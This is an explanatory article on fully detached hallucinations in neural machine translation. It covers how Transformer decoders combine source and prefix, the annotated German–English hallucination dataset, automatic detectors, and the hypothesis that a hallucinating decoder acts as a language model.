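# Fully Detached Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation and How Little They Draw on the Source

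## How a translation model combines the source with its own output

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network that has learned to translate from millions of sentence pairs. The network takes in a sentence in one language, the source, and produces a sentence in another, one piece at a time. The output usually reads well and conveys the meaning of the source. Occasionally the output is fluent but conveys none of the source's meaning, which researchers call a fully detached hallucination.

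*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example from a German–English system. The German, which looks like a line of holiday advertising, invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows on the view, breathe deeply and marvel. The system translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The English is correct and roughly on topic, since it is about a hotel, but nothing in the German supports it. A popular explanation is that the network had stopped using the German and was just continuing its own English, as a language model does. Judging that explanation takes some knowledge of how a translation network combines the source with its own output, which it does anew for every word.

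### Tokens, and one probability at a time

The network processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Many systems build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within words in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. After tens of thousands of merges, common words are single tokens and rare words are split into several.

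Write $x$ for the source tokens and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the translation. The network models the probability of the whole translation as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Detachment depends on how the model uses the two inputs it conditions on when predicting each token. The source $x$ stays the same, while the target prefix $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, the part of the translation already produced, grows by one token at each step. The prefix comes from a human translation in training but from the model itself in use, where the model conditions every later token on the ones it has already chosen.

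At the first step, the prefix contains only a start-of-sentence marker, so the prediction has to rest on the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, therefore define the source's share of the first prediction as 1. From the second token on, the model can use both the source and the prefix, and the formula doesn't specify how much each contributes. A model that ignored $x$ altogether after the first step would still satisfy the formula.

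### The encoder, attention weights and the end-of-sentence token

Nearly all research on detached hallucinations since 2018 concerns the Transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. It has two halves, each a stack of six layers. The encoder processes the source once and turns each source token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version. The decoder produces the translation.

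Both halves rely on attention, an operation that lets one position in a text collect information from others. The collecting position supplies a query vector. Each position on offer supplies a key, which the operation compares with the query, and a value, which holds what there is to collect. The operation takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. Those shares are the attention weights. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

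$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, even when none of the positions is relevant. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero passes on very little. A Transformer layer runs eight such operations (heads) in parallel, each with its own learned projections, so getting a single number per source token requires combining their weights. Guerreiro and colleagues average the heads of the last decoder layer.

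In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. Self-attention in the encoder lets every source token collect information from every other, so the encoder's output vector for a word represents that word in the context of its sentence. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) estimated that, for a six-layer German–English model, about 41% of a token's final encoder vector came from the token at the same position and the rest from other tokens.

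The source also ends in a token that corresponds to no word, the end-of-sentence (EOS) token. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the same symbol also starts the target prefix, and decoding stops when the model predicts it. After six layers of self-attention, the source EOS token's vector can carry information, and models use it. Voita and colleagues measured the influence of each source position on whole translations from English into French and found that EOS had much more influence than any other token. They guess that it helps track the distance to the end of the sentence or conveys the sentence's overall tone.

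### Inside one decoder layer

To predict token $t$, the decoder passes the vectors of the prefix tokens through its six layers. Each layer performs three steps in a fixed order.

First comes self-attention over the prefix. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no position can collect from tokens that do not yet exist. The layer then adds the vector it started from to the result and rescales the sum, an operation called layer normalisation. Adding the input back in this way is a residual connection. If $y_{t-1}$ is the vector at the latest prefix position, $y_{<t}$ stands for all the prefix vectors and LN for layer normalisation, the outcome is

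$$\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{SelfAtt}(y_{<t}) + y_{t-1}\big)$$

Next comes cross-attention. The query now comes from $\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t$, while the keys and values come from $e$, the encoder's output. This is the only place in the layer where the source gets in. Here too there is a residual connection:

$$\tilde{y}_t = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{CrossAtt}(\tilde{y}^{\,s}_t, e) + \tilde{y}^{\,s}_t\big)$$

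The bracket in the second equation contains the cross-attention term, which is built from the source, and a term that bypasses cross-attention through the residual connection. The architecture doesn't fix their relative size. If the cross-attention term is large and varies with the source, the source shapes the prediction. If it is close to zero, or about the same whatever the source, $\tilde{y}_t$ in practice depends only on the residual term.

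The last step in each layer is a small feed-forward network, again with a residual connection, which transforms each position separately and moves no information between tokens. After the sixth layer, a linear map and a softmax turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 37,000 tokens in the English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues.

In the bottom decoder layer, the residual connection carries only information from the prefix. From the second layer up, it also carries source information that cross-attention added in the layers below. Measuring how much a prediction depends on the source therefore requires tracing several routes through the decoder, and the weights of any single cross-attention layer give only part of the answer.

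### Two steps of a translation

Take the German sentence *Das Zimmer ist sauber.*, "The room is clean." Suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. The encoder then receives six: *Das*, *Zimmer*, *ist*, *sauber*, the full stop and EOS. It runs once and returns six vectors. (The probabilities and weights that follow are invented for illustration.)

At the first step, the prefix holds only the start marker. Self-attention in the bottom layer has only one position to attend to, so the vector that reaches cross-attention is the same for every source sentence. Anything specific to this sentence must come from the encoder's six vectors. After six layers, the softmax might give "The" a probability of 0.60, with "This" and "Room" less likely. "The" would be fairly likely even without the German, because so many English sentences begin with it.

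At the second step the prefix is the start marker and "The". Self-attention over these two tokens produces a vector that in effect represents an English sentence that has just had its article. Cross-attention compares this vector with the six source vectors, and one head might give 0.70 of its weight to *Zimmer*, 0.08 each to *Das* and EOS, 0.07 to *sauber*, 0.05 to *ist* and 0.02 to the full stop. The weighted sum of the values is mostly information about *Zimmer*. The layer adds it to the vector from self-attention, and after the last layer the model gives "room" a probability of 0.70. Nearly all of that probability is due to the source, since a system with only "The" to go on would spread its probability over thousands of nouns and adjectives and might give "room" a fraction of one per cent.

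At other steps, the model relies more on the prefix. When Ferrando and colleagues traced a multilingual model's predictions in a Spanish–English example back to individual input tokens, they found that "Williams" relied on the "Mr." before it, "for" on "thanks", and "into" on "introducing". The prefix is a better guide than the Spanish to English grammar and set phrases, so heavy use of the prefix at one step is not in itself a sign of trouble.

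### The language model inside the decoder

An unconditional language model estimates $p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, the same expression without the source $x$. Removing cross-attention from every decoder layer leaves masked self-attention over the prefix, feed-forward networks, residual connections and a softmax over the vocabulary, which together make a complete Transformer language model. A translation decoder therefore has all the parts it would need to continue an English sentence without any German.

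*Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) predates the Transformer and uses recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. It describes the decoder as "essentially an RNN language model that is also conditioned on source context". Because target-language text is far more plentiful than translated text, Sennrich and colleagues mixed target-language sentences into the training data in a one-to-one ratio, each paired with a single dummy word as its source. On these examples the network had to predict each token from the prefix alone. The paper describes this as training one network on two tasks, translation when the source is known and language modelling when it is not. For English to German, the method slightly improved a single system's score on BLEU, the standard automatic measure, by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

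When too many of the training examples had dummy sources, the network "unlearned" its dependence on the source, because the two tasks favour different parameters in the output layer. Forcing the source's context vector to zero on the dummy examples did not fix this. The model has to learn to depend on the source during training, and training can also weaken that dependence.

It is less clear how far this carries over to an ordinary translation model, which has never had to predict anything without a source and learned to use the prefix together with cross-attention. The architecture allows a decoder to behave as a language model, and the 2015 experiment shows that one set of weights can learn both translation and language modelling when training includes both. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model trained only to translate starts to behave as a language model by itself.

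### Choosing a translation and scoring it

A search procedure turns the formula's probabilities into a sentence. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, without revising earlier choices. Beam search keeps a handful of partial translations, extends each with possible next tokens, and retains the best handful, repeating this until the translations are complete. Vaswani and colleagues kept four partial translations, and Guerreiro and colleagues kept five. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, a 2017 comparison, reports a consistent gain of more than one BLEU point from well-tuned beam search but worse results from very large beams.

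To rank candidates, beam search adds up the logarithms of their token probabilities. Each logarithm is negative, so every extra token lowers the total and short outputs win unfairly, as *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out. The usual remedy is to correct for length. The length-normalised sequence log-probability simply divides the total by the number of tokens $L$:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, x)$$

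Suppose the six output tokens of the example, including EOS, have probabilities 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Their logarithms sum to about −1.35, and the score, which is their mean, is about −0.23. This corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.80. The score measures how confident the model is in its output, but not how much of that confidence comes from the source and how much from the prefix.

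BLEU, by contrast, requires a human translation for comparison. It counts the word sequences, up to four words long, that the system's output shares with the human version, penalises outputs that are too short, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Vaswani and colleagues' largest model scored 28.4 on an English–German test set from 2014, then a record. Because BLEU compares only the wording, a good paraphrase can score badly. In 2025, professional annotators judged the systems at WMT, the field's annual competition, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025).

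*DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25* describes a shift from specialised encoder–decoder models to general-purpose large language models, though it reports that strong encoder–decoder models were still competitive on BLEU. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then used language models to compare the candidates in pairs and choose the best. A typical large language model has no separate encoder. The source is in the prompt, in the same sequence as the growing translation, and the model uses self-attention alone to draw on both. The prediction still depends on a source and a prefix, but there is no cross-attention to inspect. Most of the experiments on detached hallucinations predate this change and used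 much smaller networks. The model in which Guerreiro and colleagues found the hallucination about friendly hotel staff has about 77 million parameters.

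## What makes a translation fully detached

The sentence about friendly hotel staff comes from a dataset that Guerreiro and colleagues built to study hallucinations in ordinary translation of unaltered inputs. They based their definition on content so that a translator could apply it by comparing a source with its output. A translation is a hallucination if its content is detached from the source. It is a fully detached hallucination if it is largely fluent and the source supports none of its content.

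The hotel sentence at least shares a topic with its German source, but other cases do not. In an example from *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021), one of the paper's small experimental models turned a German sentence about the need for intensive checks into a line beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

### Errors that come close

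Raunak and colleagues put all fluent hallucinations in one category and took them to be completely inadequate translations. Guerreiro and colleagues found that many fluent hallucinations do convey a little of the source, and added a milder category, strongly detached hallucinations. In their example, the source is a German complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm. The output, "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station," keeps only the city from the source.

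Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases that the source doesn't repeat. In one German sentence, people speak of aporia when the underlying rules make a compromise impossible. The model translated it as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Oscillatory outputs can also be fully or partly detached, but Guerreiro and colleagues found too few of them to divide by severity.

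Guerreiro and colleagues exclude two other serious errors, illustrated here with invented translations of the Stockholm sentence. "Bus tickets are too expensive" would be an undergeneration, because it leaves out the underground and the city, though the German supports everything it does include. "Bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Oslo" would contain a mistranslated name. That error could badly mislead a reader, but they regard it as a failed attempt to translate part of the source rather than as detachment.

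Other researchers define detachment differently. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on detecting hallucinations in Sinhala–English translation, cites this taxonomy but classifies swapped names and distorted numbers as "strongly detached". Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, use "detached" for any output with a major part that is unfaithful to the source, so their category covers both of Guerreiro's grades. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) uses the broader term "overgeneration" for unsupported output from large language models, and notes that this output may be only partially detached, which makes it harder to detect. Rates of "detached hallucinations" are therefore hard to compare across papers.

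### The annotated dataset

Guerreiro and colleagues trained a standard Transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs from WMT 2018 and held back the rest. Some of the held-back pairs were bad translations, so the researchers removed the doubtful ones with a filtering tool, Bicleaner, which left about 1.3 million. The model then translated the German sentence in each remaining pair.

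The 1.3 million translations were too many to read, so the researchers used ten automatic methods to find suspicious ones. Some methods compared the output with a human translation, some estimated quality without one, and others used the model's own confidence or its attention weights. For each method, they took the 250 outputs with the worst scores and another 250 drawn from the worst 0.4%, about 5,000 outputs. This gave 3,415 translations in all.

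Two professional translators, tested and trained for the task, then read each German sentence with the model's English. They decided whether the translation was correct and, if it wasn't, answered yes/no questions about what was wrong with it. Both labelled the same 400 outputs, so their agreement can be measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

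| Label | Outputs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 | 0.62 |
| Lesser translation errors | 1,073 | 0.73 for undergeneration, 0.42 for names |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 86 | 0.86 |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 90 | 0.45 |
| Fully detached hallucination | 118 | 0.89 |

The translators agreed on full detachment more than on anything else, with a score of 0.89. That score rests on few cases, since only about fourteen of the 400 outputs were fully detached if they had the same mix as the whole dataset. It is still far above the 0.45 for strong detachment, on which the two translators often disagreed. The count of 118 fully detached translations is fairly reliable, but another pair of translators might well have arrived at a number quite different from 90 for strong detachment.

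Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors in the same 3,415 outputs, compared with 294 and 1,073 in the original paper. Both pairs add up to 1,367, so the papers differ only in how they classify 29 of the incorrect outputs. This is probably because the translators could attach several labels to one output. Dale and colleagues mention that an output could be both oscillatory and wrong about a name, and when they needed a single label they kept the most severe one. That would explain the difference if Guerreiro and colleagues counted 29 such outputs as lesser errors, but neither paper confirms this.

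### How rare they are

Dividing the 118 known fully detached hallucinations by the 1.3 million translations gives a rate of about one in 11,000. Barring annotator mistakes, the true rate can only be higher, because the annotators read about a quarter of one per cent of the output. They did not read most of the 5,000 suspicious translations on each method's list, or any translation that none of the ten methods flagged. Fully detached outputs tend to get very poor scores from several methods at once, so the researchers may have found a good share of them.

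Earlier work on text similar to the training data reported hallucination rates of 0.2 to 2%, which would mean between 2,600 and 26,000 hallucinations of all kinds in 1.3 million translations. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that those figures came from noisier data, smaller training sets or weaker models. However, their own filter may have lowered the number of hallucinations they found, since it removed hundreds of thousands of messy pairs on which the model might have done worse. The 118 fully detached outputs in the dataset include only 44 different English texts.

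### Automatic stand-ins for a human reader

Before this dataset existed, most researchers identified hallucinations by rule. The best-known rule goes back to Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, a paper that later work usually cites as Lee et al. They describe hallucinations as translations "completely untethered from the source material", and their test looks for outputs that collapse when the input changes slightly. In the version that Raunak and colleagues wrote out, it goes as follows:

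1. Translate a sentence and compare the result with the human translation. Go on only if their adjusted BLEU score is above 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Insert one common word at the start of the source and translate again.
3. Compare the new translation with the model's earlier one. If their adjusted BLEU is below 0.01, count a hallucination.

According to *Hallucination*, a blog summary of the 2018 paper, the adjusted score counts only single words and two-word sequences. Suppose a model translates a German sentence as "The room is clean." but, when a stray word is added to the front of the German, translates it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The two outputs share no two-word sequence, so the score would fall to almost zero.

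This test finds provoked hallucinations, which appear when somebody alters the source or forces the target prefix. It can't find natural hallucinations, which occur on unaltered input in ordinary decoding. All the hallucinations in the annotated dataset are natural. Provoked ones can be far more common. According to the blog summary, the 2018 experiments, on a recurrent network, produced hallucinations for 73% of the sentences in a test set with greedy search and 48% with beam search. The number found also depends on which sentences a researcher alters. Raunak and colleagues tested 30 inserted words on each of 100 random training sentences, and one sentence produced a hallucination. Among the 100 sentences that the model had memorised most strongly, 51 did.

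Researchers also choose different cut-offs. Ferrando and colleagues, who changed the target prefix instead of the source, required a BLEU score of at least 20 out of 100 before the change and at most 3 after it. Xu and colleagues chose 30 and 3 after inspecting outputs by hand. Requiring a good first translation may make little difference. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found only a very weak correlation between the quality of the original translation and the model's tendency to hallucinate once the source changed.

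A larger difference from human judgement is that the test never compares the output with the source. It measures whether two translations of nearly the same sentence have anything in common. They may have nothing in common because the second is fully detached, strongly detached or oscillatory, or because it breaks off early or is still in German. Agarwal and colleagues counted all of these as hallucinations, which is consistent with their test but groups together outputs that a translator would distinguish.

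Another stand-in is chrF2, which compares the output with a human translation. It counts shared sequences of characters and gives extra weight to covering the human version. Earlier work on text unlike the training data treated any output scoring below 1% as a hallucination. When Guerreiro and colleagues applied this cut-off to their 1.3 million translations, it flagged two, probably because even unrelated English sentences share many letters. Leaving out spaces, 28 of the 35 characters in the sentence about friendly staff have a match in the human translation about rooms and windows. Since chrF2 averages over sequences of one to six characters, these single-character matches alone give a score of about 7%. The score is still useful for ranking, and most of the fully detached outputs were among the worst 0.4%, but the fixed threshold failed on clean data.

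Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to find fully detached outputs with a rule that flags a low-quality translation if the model has produced it for several different sources. The rule flagged 47 translations, of which 7 were fully detached and 18 were correct.

Automatic quality estimators need no human translation for comparison, but Guerreiro and colleagues report that the leading one, COMET-QE, missed almost all the fully detached outputs. They suspect that the training data for such tools contains too few terrible translations. Dale and colleagues had much more success with LaBSE, a model that maps sentences from many languages to vectors, placing those with similar meanings close together. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the fully detached outputs, 70% of the translations that LaBSE flagged were fully detached, against 6% for COMET-QE. Roughly one output in thirty was fully detached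 in the dataset they used. The proportion is far smaller in ordinary use, so more of the flagged translations would be false alarms.

Such similarity scores have since become a common substitute for annotators. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE, which rates a source and its translation from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), and treats any translation that scores below a threshold as a hallucination.

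### Hard cases

As the hotel example shows, a translation can be fully detached even when its topic matches the source. Dale and colleagues' guidelines for annotators in a later experiment treat a link "via a common topic" as very indirect, equivalent to no link at all. Classification is harder when a detail also matches. Had the output been "The rooms had a lovely view", the rooms and the view would come from the German and only the judgment would be new. The kappa of 0.45 suggests that translators would often disagree about whether to label this strongly detached or a plain error.

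Sometimes a model returns the German source sentence unchanged. The BLEU test counts this as a hallucination because German and English share hardly any words, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also lists output that stays in the source language as hallucinatory. Under the content-based definition, a copy can't be a hallucination, because the source supports every word of it. Raunak and colleagues left copies out of their categories for natural hallucinations, and Xu and colleagues added a check that discards them. There is good reason to exclude copies, because a copying model draws on the source as heavily as it can, and counting them would distort any test of whether hallucinating models ignore the source.

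An accurate translation into the wrong language isn't detached. If a system was supposed to produce English and produced accurate French, the output is useless to the user, but the source fully supports its content. This case has become more important with large language models. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* found that when ChatGPT hallucinated on altered inputs, it often translated into the wrong language, added material or failed to translate at all, but never produced the oscillating output typical of older systems. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts wrong-language output and refusals as hallucinations because the model has failed to follow its instructions. That category makes sense for a product team, but it is of little help in judging whether the model used the source. A tool like LaBSE, which compares meaning across languages, would probably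 rate the accurate French sentence as an excellent translation.

In one failed attempt, ChatGPT replied that the input was an English sentence and that "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". The reply conveys none of the sentence's meaning, so a strict annotator might call it fully detached. But ChatGPT could hardly have identified the language without using the input.

### A detached output and a detached process

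The translators who labelled the 3,415 outputs judged only whether the content of the German and English sentences matched. They had no access to the network's attention weights or probabilities. Guerreiro and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. They know which outputs professionals judged to be detached from the source, but not whether the model drew on the source when it produced them.

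A translation can depend on the source even when it has nothing to do with the source's meaning. For example, a particular source word might trigger a sentence that the model memorised from its training data, in which case changing that word would change the translation. Conversely, a decoder can finish a set phrase correctly from the prefix alone.

The dataset contains hints of both. The model gave "The staff were very friendly and helpful." for the German sentence about windows, and again for one about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming. For a sentence about a two-person van with a shower, it gave the same words and added a remark about a clean and comfortable room. Most of the content of those three German sentences evidently had no effect on the wording. But beam search is deterministic and the model's weights didn't change, so only the source can explain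 why these inputs led to the hotel sentence and others didn't. If the model did stop using the source, it did so after the source had influenced at least the start of the translation.

Memorisation seems to play some part. Of the 44 distinct texts, 4 were exact copies of English sentences in the training data, and Guerreiro and colleagues found that the others contained long stretches that occur there frequently. This is equally consistent with the decoder continuing familiar English from the words it has already generated and with the source triggering a stored sentence.

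The model could also translate some of these sentences correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 outputs with low model confidence, ran the model on each source ten more times with random parts of the network switched off, and used COMET-QE to select the best attempt. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the sentence about the van was translated correctly. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. For those that improved, the information in the source must have been available to the decoder, so a failure to encode the German can't be the whole explanation.

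Later work often infers, without much comment, that a translation whose content is detached from the source was also produced with little use of the source. Dale and colleagues write that hallucinations are detached from the source "by definition", and that low source contribution should therefore identify them. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) similarly infer unusual cross-attention from detached content. But the definition covers only the translation's content, so low source contribution is an empirical prediction that could be false. This held up well when Dale and colleagues measured the fully detached outputs in this dataset with ALTI+, which estimates how much the source and the prefix each contribute to a predicted token. Xu and colleagues, however, found no such drop in source contribution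 for provoked hallucinations.

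## The hypothesis that the decoder becomes a language model

The idea that a hallucinating system draws little on the source dates from 2017 and 2018, when most research was still on recurrent networks. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained five German–English systems, each on text from a single domain (law, medicine, IT, the Koran or film subtitles), and tested each on all five. Outside their own domain, the neural systems often produced fluent English that had nothing to do with the German.

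One of the subtitles was *Schaue um dich herum.*, "Look around you." The IT system translated it as "Switches to paused." and the Koran system as "Take heed of your own souls." The medical system produced the title of a work programme from the European Medicines Agency. An older phrase-based system with the same medical training text gave "Schaue by dich around.", which is easy to recognize as a failed translation. Very small training sets had a similar effect. With about 0.4 million words of English–Spanish data, a neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as the Spanish for "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination".

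Each system produced the sort of text it had seen in training, as a language model for that domain would. But the Koran system's output is a command addressed to the reader, like the German sentence, so it may reflect part of the source. Koehn and Knowles don't claim that the decoder turned into a language model. They attribute the failures to conditions that differ from those in training, and suggest looking beyond "single word predictions given perfectly matching prior sequences".

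Others soon made the stronger claim that, in one hallucination mode, "the decoder ignores context from the encoder and samples from its language mode". Voita and colleagues quote this description and credit it to both Koehn and Knowles and Agarwal and colleagues. The wording is not in Koehn and Knowles, so it probably comes from Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 paper. In *An Analysis of Source Context Dependency in Neural Machine Translation*, Ma, Li and Koehn (2018) suggested that a system may generate a sentence from "its internal language model" without making proper use of the source. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) confirmed the pattern that needed explaining: on unfamiliar text, neural systems were mostly fluent but inadequate, while phrase-based systems were mostly adequate but not fluent. By 2020, according to Voita and colleagues,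 researchers usually blamed hallucinations on too strong an influence from the target prefix.

### A strong and a weak version

Language-model mode is the supposed state in which the decoder predicts from the target prefix alone. In the notation used for translation probabilities, with $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, the claim is that during a hallucination

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \approx p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

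The strong version replaces "approximately equal" with "equal", so swapping the source for any other sentence would not affect the next token. The weak version allows the source some effect, but much less than in a normal translation.

The source has to influence at least the start of a translation, so the strong version of the hypothesis could hold only from some later token. From then on, the decoder would assign the same probabilities to everything that followed for any two inputs that had led to the same prefix.

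The hotel sentence gives a rough check. The German-English model of Guerreiro and colleagues translated the sentence about rooms and windows as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Its translation of the sentence about a van with a shower began the same way but went on to mention a clean and comfortable room. If the source had no effect by then, it is odd that one translation stopped and the other continued. This is still possible because beam search compares whole translations. When the search corrects for length, an improbable first word lowers the average score of a longer sentence less, so a difference at the start can affect where the translation ends.

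### Measuring the effect of the source on one token

The right-hand side of the formula is a problem in practice. The probability of a token given only the prefix is an average over every possible source, weighted by how likely each source is given that prefix, and nobody can compute that. A simple substitute is to give the model an unrelated source $x'$, keep the prefix the same, and compare the two probabilities of the token:

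$$r_t = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')}$$

The log-ratio uses the natural logarithm, so it is measured in nats. Suppose the prefix is "The staff were very" and the model gives "friendly" a probability of 0.62 with the true German source and 0.58 with a German sentence about tax law. (All figures in this example are invented.) The log-ratio is $\log(0.62/0.58)$, or about 0.07 nats, so the true source makes the word only 7% more likely. A properly translated word might have a probability of 0.40 with its own source and 0.001 with the unrelated one, which gives a log-ratio of $\log 400$, or about 6.0 nats. This word is less probable than "friendly" but depends far more on the source.

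If a translation is detached, its true source should make its words no more probable than a random sentence does, so the log-ratios should be close to zero. A single low value is weak evidence of detachment, because words in a set phrase can also have low values in a good translation. The sum of the log-ratios over the sentence is the log-ratio of the whole translation's probability under the two sources. This sum should be large for a correct translation, even if half its tokens are predictable from the prefix.

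The choice of $x'$ matters too. The model also produced the staff sentence for a German sentence about mobile phones. Using the German sentence as the unrelated source would give a total close to zero, even if both sources had triggered the staff sentence. Averaging over several random sources reduces this risk.

### From a detached output to a detached decoder

Researchers have rarely had such measurements when they attributed a hallucination to language-model mode. The usual reasoning starts from the output:

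1. The source supports none of the output's content.
2. Therefore the source did not shape the output.
3. The decoder's only other input is the prefix, so it must have predicted from the prefix alone, as a language model does.

Professional translators can establish the first premise, as they did for Guerreiro's dataset. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a source can influence a translation without supporting any of its content.

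The staff sentence, for example, reads like a hotel review, and its German source, which mentions rooms and a view, reads like text from a hotel's website. The decoder may have received enough information from the encoder to identify the topic as hotels but not enough to say anything specific, and then written one of the most common English sentences about hotels. In that case the source did determine the topic of the output. The van with a shower is also a place to sleep, but the third German sentence, about phones that can't do laundry or vacuuming, fits much worse, unless housework was enough to suggest a hotel. One could test this explanation by replacing the German words for "rooms" and "view" with words from another field and checking whether the output still mentions the staff.

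If the source's topic did affect the output, the log-ratios might look like the invented ones below. The unrelated source is again the sentence about tax law.

| Token | Probability, true source | Probability, unrelated source | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| staff | 0.12 | 0.004 | 3.40 |
| were | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| very | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| friendly | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
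| and | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| helpful | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The total is about 4.1 nats, and 3.4 of them come from "staff". A decoder with these probabilities would use the source to arrive at the topic of hotels and then continue almost entirely from the English it had already written. An average over the seven tokens would hide this, as would a measurement of the last few tokens alone.

The third step also has a gap. Cross-attention always passes a vector to the decoder, even if that vector is nearly the same for every source. The vector would then still affect the predictions, but the predictions would not depend on which source the decoder had. Ma and colleagues tested the separate question of whether such a decoder behaves like a competent language model.

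### Repetition, low confidence and instability

Three findings from Guerreiro and colleagues bear indirectly on the hypothesis. The first is that fully detached outputs contain long stretches of English that are common in the training data. A language model would produce these, but so would a decoder that recalls a partly memorized sentence in response to the source. The repetition therefore supports the idea that the later words came from the prefix, but it is little evidence about where the first words came from.

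The second is confidence. Of the detectors that need no human translation, length-normalised log-probability worked best, and it did about as well as COMET, a strong neural metric that compares the output with a human translation. Fully detached hallucinations were among the easiest to catch this way. The hypothesis predicts low confidence, at least at the start, because a model without a usable source has to spread its probability over many possible sentences. In the invented table, the mean log-probability is about −0.87 for the hallucination, against −0.23 for the invented translation of "The room is clean." The tokens "The" and "staff" account for more than half of the hallucination's total log-probability. Low confidence is weak evidence for the hypothesis, though, because a model that was using a difficult source would also be unsure. Many less serious errors also had low log-probabilities.

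Third, hallucinations tended to change a great deal when Guerreiro and colleagues translated the same sources again with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Many of the new translations were good, and choosing the best of ten cut the rate of hallucinations to a third.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation, and that the model is usually not stuck in a hallucinatory mode. This counts against the idea that the model is in a lasting language-model mode for a given sentence, but it is compatible with the decoder entering that mode partway through. If "The staff" scores slightly higher than a correct opening, a small disturbance to the network can reverse their ranking and give the decoder a prefix that agrees with the source.

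This repair worked least well on fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues link this to near-copies in the training data, which would give certain sentences more influence on the model. So "bad luck" is the weakest explanation for the hallucinations that best fit the definition.

### Exposure bias and minimum risk training

Exposure bias is one possible explanation for why a decoder trained to translate relies so much on its own words. During training, the prefix always comes from a human translation, a practice known as teacher forcing. When the prefix is "The staff were very", for example, the source is about staff. The model never has to learn what to do when prefix and source disagree. In use, the prefix may contain the model's own mistakes, and the model may continue from them because the prefix was always reliable in training.

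Researchers disagreed about how much this matters. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, mention earlier work which argued that the role of spreading errors was overstated. They tested it with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model itself has produced. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss, or risk. For one source sentence $x$ it is

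$$R(x) = \sum_{c \in C(x)} p(c \mid x)\,\Delta(c, y)$$

$C(x)$ is the set of candidate translations of $x$, $p(c \mid x)$ is the model's probability for candidate $c$, and $\Delta(c, y)$ is the difference between that candidate and the human translation $y$. Training minimises the sum of these risks over all sentence pairs. Wang and Sennrich used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score as the loss. Because they could not list every candidate, they sampled four from the model and rescaled the samples' probabilities to add up to 1.

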